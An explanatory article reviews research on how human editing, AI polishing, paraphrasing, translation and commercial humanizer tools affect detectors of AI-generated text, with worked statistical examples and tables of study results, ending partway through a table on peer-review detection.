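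Editing destroys evidence of where a text came from when different drafts lead to the same final wording. The parent cut the chatbot's opening sentence, with its "lifeline for families and neighbours", to "A footbridge gets people across a stream". If the neighbour had written "Footbridges are there for getting people over streams", the parent might have edited it to the same sentence. A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which draft it came from. If the parent had only added a signature, all the evidence would have remained.

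*Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) gives a way to measure how much evidence can survive. For every pair of possible drafts, you compare the final texts that the editor might make from each. The largest TV among all these pairs is the Dobrushin coefficient, and:

TV between final texts ≤ Dobrushin coefficient × TV between drafts

If the drafts have a TV of 0.9 and the editor's coefficient is 0.3, the final texts have a TV of at most 0.27, so no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.73. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) extends this kind of bound to networks with many steps.

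Nobody can measure the coefficient of a real editor. For light editing it will be close to 1, because you can usually tell which of two very different drafts a lightly edited letter came from. We can therefore prove that this kind of editing can't add evidence about the origin, but we need experiments to find out how much it removes. In *LLMTrace* (2025), for example, detectors did well when AI had filled gaps in a text or continued it, and much worse when people had edited AI text by hand.

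The condition can also fail. A parent who knows that the draft came from a chatbot may look for words like "lifeline" to remove, but leave the same words in a draft written by a neighbour. The editing then depends directly on the draft's origin, and a suspicious absence of such words could in principle be evidence of AI. More worryingly, people who start from AI drafts may differ from people who don't. For example, they might be busier or less confident in English. A detector could then do better than chance by picking up signs of the kind of person who tends to use AI, which would be a poor reason to accuse any individual.

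In outline-based writing, AI contributes only the plan. The chatbot's plan for the footbridge letter had four points. Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between AI plans and human plans for such letters is 0.4. Then a detector that wrongly flags 1% of letters with human plans can catch at most 41% of those with AI plans, even if it analyzes the letters perfectly. The same limit applies to a detector of AI ideas, like Rajendhran and colleagues', though it may get closer to the limit than a detector of AI wording.

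A longer letter wouldn't raise the limit on detection, because the parent could write 200 words or 2,000 from the same four points, and all the extra words would be the parent's own. Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy would require either more plans, such as those behind several separate letters, or a more detailed plan in which AI made more of the choices.

### Why AI polishing is different

When AI polishes a human draft, it leaves its own traces in the final text. How this affects the evidence of where the text came from depends on what you want to know.

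The inequality still applies if you want to know who wrote the draft. Human and AI drafts can't become easier to tell apart after the same model has polished both in the same way. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* reports a related comparison in which AI edited only the human drafts. Its detector separated the human drafts from a fixed set of AI outputs with an AUROC of 0.935 before editing and 0.777 after heavy editing.

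Polishing a human draft with AI creates evidence that AI changed the words. Suppose half of a set of human drafts are chosen at random and polished. The total variation distance (TV) between the two halves is 0 before the polishing and higher afterwards. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the goal is now to detect the polishing itself, which happened after the drafts were finished.

*MixDetect* (2026) measured how much AI had edited a text. As expected, the score rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited AI-generated text, and hardly changed when people edited human text. The traces left by AI editing may be less uniform than those in AI drafts, since Shan and colleagues found a consistent style among AI writers but not among AI editors. Even when a high score correctly indicates that AI polished a text's wording, it provides little evidence of who had the ideas.

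### Diluting the evidence

Some AI words usually survive a person's edits and may look as much like AI writing as they did before, but they are now mixed with human words. This mixing weakens a detector, and a simple model shows how quickly.

Suppose a detector gives each token a score, the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and AI tokens score 0.2 standard deviations higher than human ones on average. A single score is almost useless for telling AI text from human text, with a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.08. But the detector adds up the scores of 500 tokens and flags the text if the total is above a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed.

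The expected total for a 500-token text written entirely by AI is 500 × 0.2 = 100 units higher than for a human text of the same length, where a unit is the standard deviation of one token's score. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the length, so it is √500, or about 22.4 units. The average AI text is therefore 4.47 standard deviations above the average human text. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, so about 98% of AI texts exceed it.

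If only some of the tokens are AI, and they are scattered through the text, the distance shrinks in proportion:

distance = AI share × 0.2 × √(number of tokens)

| AI share of tokens | Distance from average human text | Texts caught | Tokens needed to catch 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.47 | 98% | 500 |
| Half | 2.24 | 46% | 2,000 |
| A quarter | 1.12 | 11% | 8,000 |
| A tenth | 0.45 | 3% | 50,000 |

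Human tokens add as much random variation as the AI tokens they replace, but none of the signal. The length needed for detection grows as one over the square of the AI share, so a text with a quarter of the AI share must be sixteen times as long to be detected as reliably. When a tenth of the text is AI-generated, the detector catches only 3% of such texts, compared with the 1% of human texts it flags by mistake.

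AI tokens are easier to detect when they are all together. Suppose the quarter is a single block of 125 tokens, and the detector tests four windows of 125 tokens separately. Four tests give four chances of a false alarm, so each window needs a stricter threshold, 2.81 standard deviations, to keep the total false positive rate at about 1%. The window with the AI block scores on average 2.24 standard deviations above a human one, and the detector catches it about 28% of the time, compared with 11% when it tests the whole text at once. This is why passage-level detectors have a stronger signal in segmented text than in blended text. But the 28% depends on the window lining up with the block. If the block falls half in one window and half in the next, the detection rate drops to about 9%, which is lower than for testing the whole text.

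The 0.2 is invented, and real tokens are not independent. If neighbouring tokens tend to repeat the same evidence, 500 of them provide less evidence than 500 independent tokens would. Commercial detectors also don't simply add up token scores, so these percentages are not predictions about any particular product.

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, use much the same model for watermarks, in which each token either still carries the watermark's signal or, if edited, contributes only noise. They simulated edits to 400-token watermarked texts from a small language model, with the detector's false positive rate set at 1%. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced the share of texts detected from 87.8% to 64.7%. When the replaced tokens were instead those with the strongest signal, the share fell to 30.2%.

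Simple dilution by the random synonyms would cause a fall to only about 84%. The actual fall was probably larger because this watermark chooses each token partly based on the tokens before it, so replacing one token also spoils the signal in those that follow.

Li and colleagues also show that adding up the scores isn't always the best method. In their theory, the share of tokens that still carry the watermark shrinks with the text's length n as n^(−p), and the signal is weaker when a second number, q, is larger. The best test can make both error rates approach zero if q + 2p is less than 1, and no test can if it is more than 1. For tests that add up scores, the boundary is at best q + p = 1/2. When q is close to 0, both boundaries require a share larger than roughly 1/√n, which is the square law in the table. When q is 0.4 and the text has 10,000 tokens, the best test needs a share of very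 roughly 6%, while adding up scores needs about 40%.

Li and colleagues' own test comes closer to the best result by comparing the whole spread of token scores with the spread expected from human text. Such a method helps most when a few tokens each have a strong signal. It would help very little in the 500-token example, where every AI token has a weak signal.

Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, studied the reverse case, in which an article written by ChatGPT contains a few human sentences. Their method tests the perplexity of each sentence, then checks whether the article has more unusual sentences than chance would produce. A person edited 18 AI-written biographies of 51 to 80 sentences, changing 10% to 29% of the sentences in each. The method's score rose for all 18. But with the better of two scoring models and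 a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, it identified only 12 of them as edited, and it also flagged 3 of the 18 unedited biographies.

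## Testing detectors on AI text that has been edited

Researchers usually measure how much evidence editing removes by taking AI drafts that a detector catches, editing them, and running the detector again. The leading detectors are close to perfect before the editing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a check in which Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on texts by recent AI models. When such a detector misses a draft after editing, the editing is very probably the reason.

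A test should include several kinds of change, because each interferes with different evidence:

| Kind of change | What it alters | Evidence it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand editing | Whatever a person decides to change, including facts | Any kind of trace, but only where the person rewrites |
| Paraphrase by AI | Words and sentence structure, ideally not the meaning | The first model's vocabulary and phrasing, though the paraphraser adds its own |
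| Translation | Nearly every word | The same, with the translation software adding its own phrasing |
| Character-level changes | The characters in the file, often with no visible difference | The tokens, so the detector's input no longer matches what a reader sees |
| Requests for another style | The draft itself, before anyone edits it | The usual AI style that classifiers learn from their training examples |
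| Commercial humanizers | Words, sentence structure or both, depending on the product | Whatever the product's developer thinks detectors respond to |

A humanizer is a service that rewrites text so that detectors score it as human. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools for their employer, Pangram. Some were language models instructed to write like a person, while others mainly replaced words with synonyms.

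### Rewriting by software

Human texts go through many of the same changes. Grammar checkers reword them, formatting leaves stray characters in them, and people translate them. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore made the same changes to human and AI texts before testing nine detectors that anyone can download. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of unchanged human texts.

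Invisible characters had the largest effect. One detector, which uses only the average probability of a text's words, flagged 98% of the human texts containing these characters, and Binoculars flagged 62%. Most earlier tests changed only the AI texts. In such a test, the first detector would have seemed to improve, with its AUROC rising from 0.75 to almost 1. When both human and AI texts contained the characters, its AUROC fell to 0.58. Removing the characters before scoring returned every detector to its normal performance, so a test with invisible characters mostly measures whether the software removes them.

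Cleaning a text can't restore words that an edit has replaced. When a program swapped about a fifth of the words for synonyms, the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. A synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces in an AI draft, so the swaps removed the predictable wording that Binoculars measures. Detection rates for the two trained classifiers in the test fell much less, but each had caught less than a quarter of the AI texts before the swaps.

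Paraphrasing whole sentences had a smaller, mixed effect. After a 2023 paraphrasing model reworded the AI texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, but the share of AI texts it caught at the strict threshold fell from 74% to 68%. This can happen because the paraphraser made the AI texts' scores more uniform. Many texts that had scored like human writing moved up, which raised the AUROC, while some of the highest scorers dropped below the threshold. The paraphraser evidently added a style of its own, since Binoculars also flagged 14% of the human texts after they were paraphrased.

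*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar result for ChatGPT texts that a small language model rewrote. Light rewriting made the texts easier to detect. Heavier rewriting moved their scores towards 0.5, which indicates uncertainty, but not down to the level of human texts. Someone who saw only the label "human" would miss that uncertainty.

A test that edits the AI texts should edit the human texts too, as translation shows most clearly. Shill and Nandi used software to translate texts into another language and back, then scored them with detectors including RADAR, a 2023 classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing model. RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.96 when only the AI texts were translated. When the human texts were translated as well, its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 37% of the human texts, so it would be a poor choice for judging people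 who use translation software.

The same test should include unedited AI text written in a requested style, because asking for another style also makes AI text less typical, as the imitations of particular authors in Epoch AI's test showed.

### Editing by people

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of detectors on AI text edited by hand. It contains 2,187 requests, each answered once by a person and once by one of ten downloadable AI models. The tasks included summarising, rewriting and creative writing. Then 25 experienced editors revised the AI answers, correcting facts, removing invented material and improving the style. The editors were trying to produce good answers, not to fool a detector. For comparison, two larger AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, edited the same answers.

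Artemova and colleagues ran 33 detector configurations, many of which were the same method with different scoring models. For Binoculars, the AUROC for telling AI answers from human ones fell from 0.84 to 0.61 after experts edited the AI answers, but only to between 0.78 and 0.80 after AI edited them. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the AI-edited answers were about half as long as the expert-edited ones, which should have made them harder to detect. Expert editing had less effect on a detector that measures the average probability of the words with a newer scoring model. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

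The study concludes that moderate expert edits can confuse detectors, while edits by advanced AI models make little difference. But the expert edits were heavier than "moderate" suggests. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each answer, but the editors changed about 70% on average, and some said it was easier to rewrite whole sections. The study also included no commercial detectors, and its figures are out of date because the AI answers came from much older models. The contrast between human and AI editors still makes sense, because only the human editors replace AI wording with human wording.

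Thai and colleagues, three of whom worked at Pangram, later ran EditLens on the same answers. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates how much AI contributed to the wording. The experts' edits lowered the score by 0.33 on average, and 88.9% of the answers scored lower after editing. The drop varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. When AI edited 412 AI texts in a separate trial, the average score fell by only 0.05.

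Whether a fall of 0.33 is a failure depends on what the reader wants to find out. Artemova and colleagues count an AI answer as AI-generated however much an editor changes it, so by their standard a lower score makes a miss more likely. EditLens is supposed to measure AI wording, and there is less of it after a person has rewritten half the sentences. The fall should worry an instructor who wants to know whether an essay began as an AI draft, but an editor who wants to know how much of the final wording came from AI should expect it.

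### Which types of detector hold up

Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, compared three types of detector. One was Binoculars, another was a trained classifier, and the last used five simple measures of style, such as average word length and how much sentence length varies. The two researchers put 201 AI texts through one commercial humanizer and mixed them with 201 human texts. They report F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of AI texts caught:

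| Detector | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Trained classifier | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Five style measures | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Binoculars' score fell the most. It had also done much worse when Shill and Nandi replaced words with synonyms. The combination had the best result before humanizing but was hardly better than the style measures alone afterwards. None of the results after humanizing is good, since a program that labeled all 402 texts as AI-generated would score 0.67 under the usual definition of F1. The sample is small, so the ranking of the last three rows is uncertain.

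Training a classifier on rewritten text should make it less sensitive to rewriting, and results for RADAR, which was trained this way, give some support for this. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors on very short texts, mostly single sentences. RADAR had an AUROC of 0.79 on AI sentences before paraphrasing and 0.80 after three rounds, while Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.67 to 0.57 and Binoculars from 0.58 to 0.43. Seven general-purpose language models asked to judge the sentences were close to chance even before paraphrasing, so their scores had little room to fall.

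RADAR performed poorly even on unedited text. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 6% of the AI sentences, both before and after paraphrasing. On the longer answers in Beemo, it did about as well as chance at telling unedited AI text from human text (its AUROC was 0.51). A detector's performance can stay stable under editing because it was poor to begin with, so a test has to report performance both before and after editing.

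Zha and colleagues also had AI paraphrase the human sentences. RADAR distinguished these paraphrases from paraphrased AI sentences with an AUROC of 0.63, and the other detectors scored near 0.5, which is chance. We would expect scores this low if AI paraphrasing erases the evidence of where both texts came from.

These studies suggest that detectors based on word probabilities are the most fragile when the wording changes, and that trained classifiers hold up better if their training covered similar changes. But all of these detectors are free research tools. Schools and publishers mostly pay for commercial detectors, whose results on humanized text differ sharply.

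### Conflicting results for commercial detectors

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a University of Notre Dame study, used 642 abstracts of published English articles in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 were from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots, and 336 were from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract. It refined the abstract once without seeing the rest of the article and once with the article available, and it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers scored the originals and the AI versions with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, ran them all through one commercial humanizer, and scored them again. They used a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

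The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged. Where there are two figures, they are for the two periods.

| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstract, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Refined by AI from the abstract only | 64% and 80% | 38% and 49% |
| Refined by AI with the article | 80% and 82% | 45% and 51% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% in both | 84% and 85% |
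| All AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% and 3.4% | 4.0% and 3.9% |

If all three AI versions count as AI text, the detectors missed between 13.5% and 44.2% of them before humanizing and between 96.0% and 98.5% afterwards. The first range understates how well the detectors found AI drafts, because most of the misses were human abstracts that AI had refined. When AI wrote the abstract itself, Pangram missed less than 3% and GPTZero about 15%. After humanizing, the detectors missed nearly everything, including abstracts that AI had written itself.

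Human researchers wrote the originals of the refined abstracts, and many institutions would allow an author to improve the wording with AI. Pangram and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 80% of the versions that AI had refined from the abstract alone. Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest author who uses AI for editing runs a greater risk of punishment than a cheat who uses a humanizer.

That comparison is fair as a warning about policy, but it uses two definitions of an error. A refined abstract counts as a miss in the first calculation if the detector doesn't flag it, and as a possible injustice in the second if the detector does. An appendix to the study explains this and warns against combining the two rates into a single accuracy figure.

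The experiment also has several limits:

- The instructions for refining asked Gemini to make the abstract sound better and more human-like, and to make at least some changes. This is a bigger intervention than correcting grammar, so the 38% to 80% may not apply to authors who only do that.
- Nobody checked whether the humanized abstracts still meant the same thing. They had grown from 180 words to 229 on average, so the humanizer had added something.
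- The abstracts from 2023 to 2025 may already have contained AI wording. The flags on 15% and 9% of them are therefore not confirmed false positives, and some of the "human" abstracts that Gemini refined may not have been entirely human.
- The study used one model for rewriting, one humanizer with one configuration, and published abstracts instead of student essays.

Jabarian and Imas had found almost the opposite for Pangram a year earlier. They ran all the AI passages in their Chicago test through a different commercial humanizer. Depending on the genre and the model that wrote the passage, Pangram missed 0% to 5% of the humanized passages, Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. Pangram caught every humanized novel excerpt and résumé, the longest passages, and did slightly worse on short reviews.

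Pangram worked against one humanizer and failed against another. Differences between the humanizers may explain this, but the studies also used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of text. No one has repeated either experiment while changing only one of these three factors, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. GPTZero did badly in both studies, and much worse in the later one.

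More recently, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analysed results from a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers on the same 33 AI texts every month and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. The brand that Karr and colleagues had used did poorly in October 2026, when the detectors gave its output an average probability of only 0.13 of being human. Averages for the other brands ranged up to 0.96. Again the texts and most of the detectors were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does mean that nobody should quote "96% missed" as a lasting fact about that humanizer or about Pangram.

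Test results go out of date quickly. A detector's developers can train it on the output of a successful humanizer, and the humanizer's developers can then change their product. The AI models that write the drafts also change, and Shill and Nandi found that for eight of their nine detectors, the choice of model mattered more than any edit they tested. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing "arms race" and recommend routine public audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

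### Retraining on rewritten text

In Pangram's 2025 study, GPTZero detected 99.7% of AI-written academic texts before they were humanized and 60.0% afterwards, at a false positive rate of 5%. To study this kind of retraining, Masrour and colleagues then trained two versions of their own classifier, one with humanized text and one without. Humanized text made up only 0.68% of the first version's training data, so the researchers repeated that text 18 times.

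They humanized both human and AI texts and kept the original labels, so a human essay rewritten by a humanizer was still labeled human. If they had humanized only the AI texts, the network could have learned to treat any sign of a humanizer as evidence of AI. It would then have flagged an essay that a student wrote and ran through a paraphrasing tool. Because the training data includes both kinds, the network has to rely on whatever remains of the original text rather than on traces of the humanizer.

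Masrour and colleagues sorted the 19 humanizers into three tiers by quality. The best preserved the tone and level of the original, while the worst added nonsense phrases and invented citations. Training the classifier on the output of all 19 noticeably raised its false positive rate, but training it on the best tier alone kept the rate low and still improved detection of humanized text, including text from tools it had not seen. A plausible explanation is that the worst tools damage a text so badly that little evidence of its source remains, so the classifier learns to associate clumsy writing with AI.

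*Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) describes another defence, in which a model tries to reconstruct the text as it was before paraphrasing and an ordinary detector scores the reconstruction. On Reddit posts, this raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.77 to as much as 0.89, but on another collection, the weaker of two versions of the method lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86. Shill and Nandi tried the simpler approach of paraphrasing every text again and scoring the new versions. This made Fast-DetectGPT worse, because the new paraphrases mostly reflected the paraphraser.

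Any such defence is harder than evasion. Someone hiding an AI draft needs only one version of it to get past the detector, while the detector's developers have to recognise the output of every humanizer, including future ones, without flagging more human writers. Collecting examples is also expensive, and Masrour and colleagues collected only as much text as a basic one-month subscription to each service allowed. Developers can also train a rewriter specifically to evade detectors. Shill and Nandi cite one by Ranganath and Ramesh (2026). After it rewrote AI texts, detectors caught an average of 0.1% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

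Keeping the false positive rate low is the harder part of the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 200 are humanized AI drafts and the rest contain no AI writing. Retraining raises the share of humanized drafts that a detector catches from 4% to 60%, but it also raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The detector now catches 112 more AI drafts and wrongly flags 88 more students. Nearly half of the additional flags are false accusations, even though the detection rate, the usual measure of success, improved greatly. A developer might therefore reasonably accept missing some humanized text.

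### What a sound test reports

A result for "Pangram" or "GPTZero" means little without the version and the date. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives dates for both detectors and Pangram's version number, so readers can tell when the results are out of date. Readers also need the version and date for the humanizer and for the AI model that wrote the drafts.

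Researchers should also report the threshold they used in a test. In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues tested whether Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to possible answers, could tell if a person or AI had written passages based on American government documents. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the human passages, Jev caught 57% of the humanized ones. At the more obvious threshold of 0.5, it flagged 24% of the human passages as AI. The first result is a best case because the researchers chose the threshold using the same human passages they were testing. It is better to set the threshold on one group of unedited human texts and keep it fixed while measuring errors on different texts. The results should include false positives among human texts edited in the same way as the AI texts.

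Length can change the results just as much. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, the share of AI texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's share rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. A teacher who marks short exam answers would not see either problem in an average over texts of all lengths.

Anyone reporting a test also needs to state who or what edited the text and how much of it changed. The Beemo guidelines called for changes to 20% to 40% of the text, but the editors changed 70%, so reporting only the instructions would have been misleading. "Paraphrased" is also vague, since it could mean replacing a few words with synonyms or rewriting the whole text three times.

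Finally, a test should check whether the edited text still means what the draft did. Hiding a text's origin is easy if the result can be nonsense, and a humanizer that ruins an essay is less of a threat to a school than one that preserves it. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to check whether numbers, names and quotations survived humanizing. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to words inside quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases rather than things anyone had said. Counting only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools still altered something in at least a fifth of the documents. There were only 20 suitable documents per tool, and AI systems, not people, checked the program's accuracy. The tools that were better at evading detectors were not clearly better or worse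 at preserving these details.

Most tests that check meaning use a general similarity score, which can stay high when a single fact changes. For example, an AI passage in Jabarian and Imas's appendix gives brief advice about respectful terms for people of short stature. The humanized version gives much the same advice but attributes it to a 2017 recommendation by a "Council of Mayo Clinic", which does not appear in the original.

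## Telling AI-polished human writing from AI drafts

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and classify a human draft as an AI draft because AI polished it. Many schools and journals allow AI polishing but forbid AI drafts, so a detector is only useful to them if it can tell the two apart.

### Detectors and light polishing

Saha and Feizi (2025) tested this in *Almost AI, Almost Human* with a dataset called APT-Eval. They took 300 human texts written before AI writing became common, 50 each from blogs, emails, news stories, video game reviews, scientific abstracts and TED talks. Five language models polished each text in 11 ways. Four prompts asked for a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven asked the model to edit a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%. Saha and Feizi then removed the versions whose meaning had drifted too far, which left about 15,000.

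At the lightest level of polishing, GPT-4o mostly corrected errors in one blog post. It capitalized "i" and "bethany", added a few commas, and changed "better then i expected" to "better than I expected". A school that allows spell-checkers would find it hard to object to these changes.

Saha and Feizi ran twelve detectors, setting each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the 300 human texts and 300 AI ones. Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the unpolished human texts. After extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o, they flagged between 10% and 75%. GLTR, a 2019 tool based on how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged 7% of the unpolished texts, 27% after a request to edit 1% of the words, and 41% after extremely minor polishing. One plausible explanation is that mistakes are among the least predictable words in a text, so correcting a few removes some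 of the best evidence of a human writer.

More polishing had surprisingly little effect on how often detectors flagged texts. One classifier flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts at the 1% polishing level and 9.6% at the 75% level. A flag from either detector was therefore almost useless for judging how much AI had polished a text.

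The levels were closer together than their names suggest, because the models didn't follow the instructions exactly. *Almost AI, Almost Human* measures the changes by edit distance, a count of the characters that differ between two texts, scaled here from 0 to 1. Saha and Feizi found that GPT-4o's edits averaged 0.16 when they asked it to polish 10% of the words and only 0.38 when they asked for 75%. But GPT-4o's minor and major versions averaged 0.35 and 0.65, a large enough difference that a good measure of AI involvement should have detected it.

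The results also depended on which model did the polishing. On average, the detectors flagged 46% of the texts polished by Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3. The paper's most alarming figures for commercial detectors come from Llama 2. After it made "extremely minor" edits, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. These figures are close to a worst case, because Llama 2 was probably rewriting much more than the prompt allowed. Only 196 of its 300 versions at this level stayed close enough in meaning to the originals to be included, compared with 297 of GPT-4o's.

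Newer tools have replaced many of the twelve detectors. Two were trained on text from GPT-2 and another on text from early ChatGPT, and Fast-DetectGPT has largely replaced a fourth, DetectGPT. The tested versions of Pangram and GPTZero are also out of date because both companies have changed how their products treat polished text. APT-Eval's flag rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but its texts are still useful for testing them.

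GPTZero added an "AI Polished" tag to its mixed category. Napier explains in *Behind the Scenes* that the company asked AI to polish or rewrite human texts and kept only the results whose edit distance from the original fell between two limits. It discarded lightly changed versions as too similar to human text and heavily changed ones as too similar to AI text. In one rejected example, AI had reworded a news story about Scottish mountain plants almost completely while keeping its main findings. On the company's own benchmark, the new version of its detector labeled 65% of AI-edited documents as mixed, 24% as AI and 11% as human. A competitor, Copyleaks, labeled 79% of them as AI. Leaving out the borderline cases made GPTZero's categories easier to separate, but real writers will still submit such texts.

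### How EditLens scores the amount of editing

Thai and colleagues built EditLens, a detector that estimates how much AI changed a text. To train it, they collected human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages written before ChatGPT. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts, with prompts ranging from "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text" to "Make this an A paper". Only 6 of the study's 303 prompts were about grammar, while 59 asked for more detail, so most of the editing was fairly heavy. The training set has 60,000 texts, a little over a third of them AI-edited and the rest split evenly between human texts and AI drafts.

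Thai and colleagues tried two ways of calculating the target score that the network learns to predict for each edited text. Both compare the edited text with the human original.

The first uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that represents its content. You can think of the list as an arrow. Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point in the same direction and gets smaller as they diverge, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Thai and colleagues treat a distance of 0.03 or less as no meaningful editing and a distance of 0.15 or more as a complete AI rewrite. Between those cut-offs:

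target = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

Suppose AI polishes the parent's letter about the footbridge, and the result has a cosine similarity of 0.925 to the parent's draft. The distance is 0.075, so the target is 0.045 / 0.12, or 0.375. If AI had only corrected the spelling, the distance might be 0.01, which gives a target of 0. A thorough rewrite with a distance of 0.2 would have a target of 1.

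The second measure, soft n-grams, counts how many short overlapping phrases in the edited text are close in meaning to some phrase in the original. If 30 of the 50 phrases in the polished letter have a match, 40% are new. This measure has cut-offs of 0.06 and 0.72, so the target would be (0.40 − 0.06) / (0.72 − 0.06), or about 0.52. Deleting text doesn't count as a change, because every phrase that remains still has a match.

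The training software uses the parent's draft only to calculate the target. The network learns to predict that target from the polished letter alone, because the original draft isn't available in real use. The best version of EditLens sorts the targets into four bands, estimates the probability that a text belongs in each band, and combines these probabilities into a single score.

Thai and colleagues also checked whether the two measures matched what readers notice. Three readers experienced with AI writing compared 100 pairs of edited texts and chose the one in each pair that they thought AI had changed more. Excluding ties, agreement among the readers and either measure was about 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is decent agreement, but people differ about what counts as a lot of editing.

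EditLens classified texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for an older version of Pangram. EditLens had an advantage in this comparison because the test texts came from the same sources and AI models as its training data. Its F1 score, averaged over the three categories, fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, a kind of text that wasn't in its training data, and to 0.850 on text from Llama 3.3, a model that wasn't used to produce that data. These drops are fairly small, but Thai and colleagues tested only one new kind of text and one new model.

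EditLens also did better on APT-Eval. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with edit distance, compared with 0.62 for the older Pangram, which gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1.

Pangram employed most of EditLens's developers and released a commercial version, Pangram 3.0, in December 2025, so it had an interest in showing that the amount of editing can be measured. Thai and colleagues have released the model and data for non-commercial use, which lets other researchers check the results.

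### What an editing score leaves out

Thai and colleagues also applied nine of the preset edits in Grammarly, a writing assistant, to 197 human texts. EditLens gave the lowest scores to texts edited with "Fix any mistakes" and the highest to those edited with "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed".

The two highest-scoring edits are summarizing a text and making it more detailed. Both score highly because they change a lot of the text. An accurate summary contains only claims that were already in the original, but a more detailed version needs added details, which AI has to supply if the writer doesn't. An editor therefore can't tell from the score whether AI contributed any of the argument.

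The score can be wrong about the amount of editing too. According to Thai and colleagues' mathematics, the best possible predictor gives the average amount of editing over all the originals that could have led to the text. That average may be far too low for a writer who is still learning English and had AI rewrite every sentence.

Treating the score as a measure of effort would be an even bigger mistake. Someone could spend a weekend writing a draft and then have AI rewrite it in ten seconds, or spend the weekend giving a chatbot instructions without writing any of the text themselves.

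The upper cut-off also affects what the label "AI" means. If the AI-edited version of a human draft is at a distance of 0.15 or more from the original, its target is 1, the same as for a text that AI wrote from scratch. Thai and colleagues chose this because they considered such a document to have been, in effect, completely rewritten by AI. A detector trained this way can therefore be working as intended when it labels a text "AI" even though a person wrote the first draft. This is consistent with the Dartmouth provost's account of how he wrote the column that Pangram scored at 100%.

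### A test on 50,000 peer reviews

Several conferences let researchers use AI to polish, but not generate, their peer reviews of one another's papers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether detectors can tell polished reviews from generated ones. Its first author, Rounak Saha, is not the Saha behind APT-Eval.

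The study started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers from conferences held between 2013 and 2017. AI models polished these reviews and generated new ones, with different amounts of human input. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 produced an easier set, with one prompt for each kind of review. A harder set covered fewer papers but used five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four prompts for each kind. With 2,000 humanized reviews, the total came to 50,156 reviews.

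For the polished reviews, the AI model received only the human review, with instructions to improve the language and keep the content. Rounak Saha and colleagues discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector labeled "AI". Every row except the last uses the harder set.

| Review | What the AI model received | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
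|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, basic prompt | The paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
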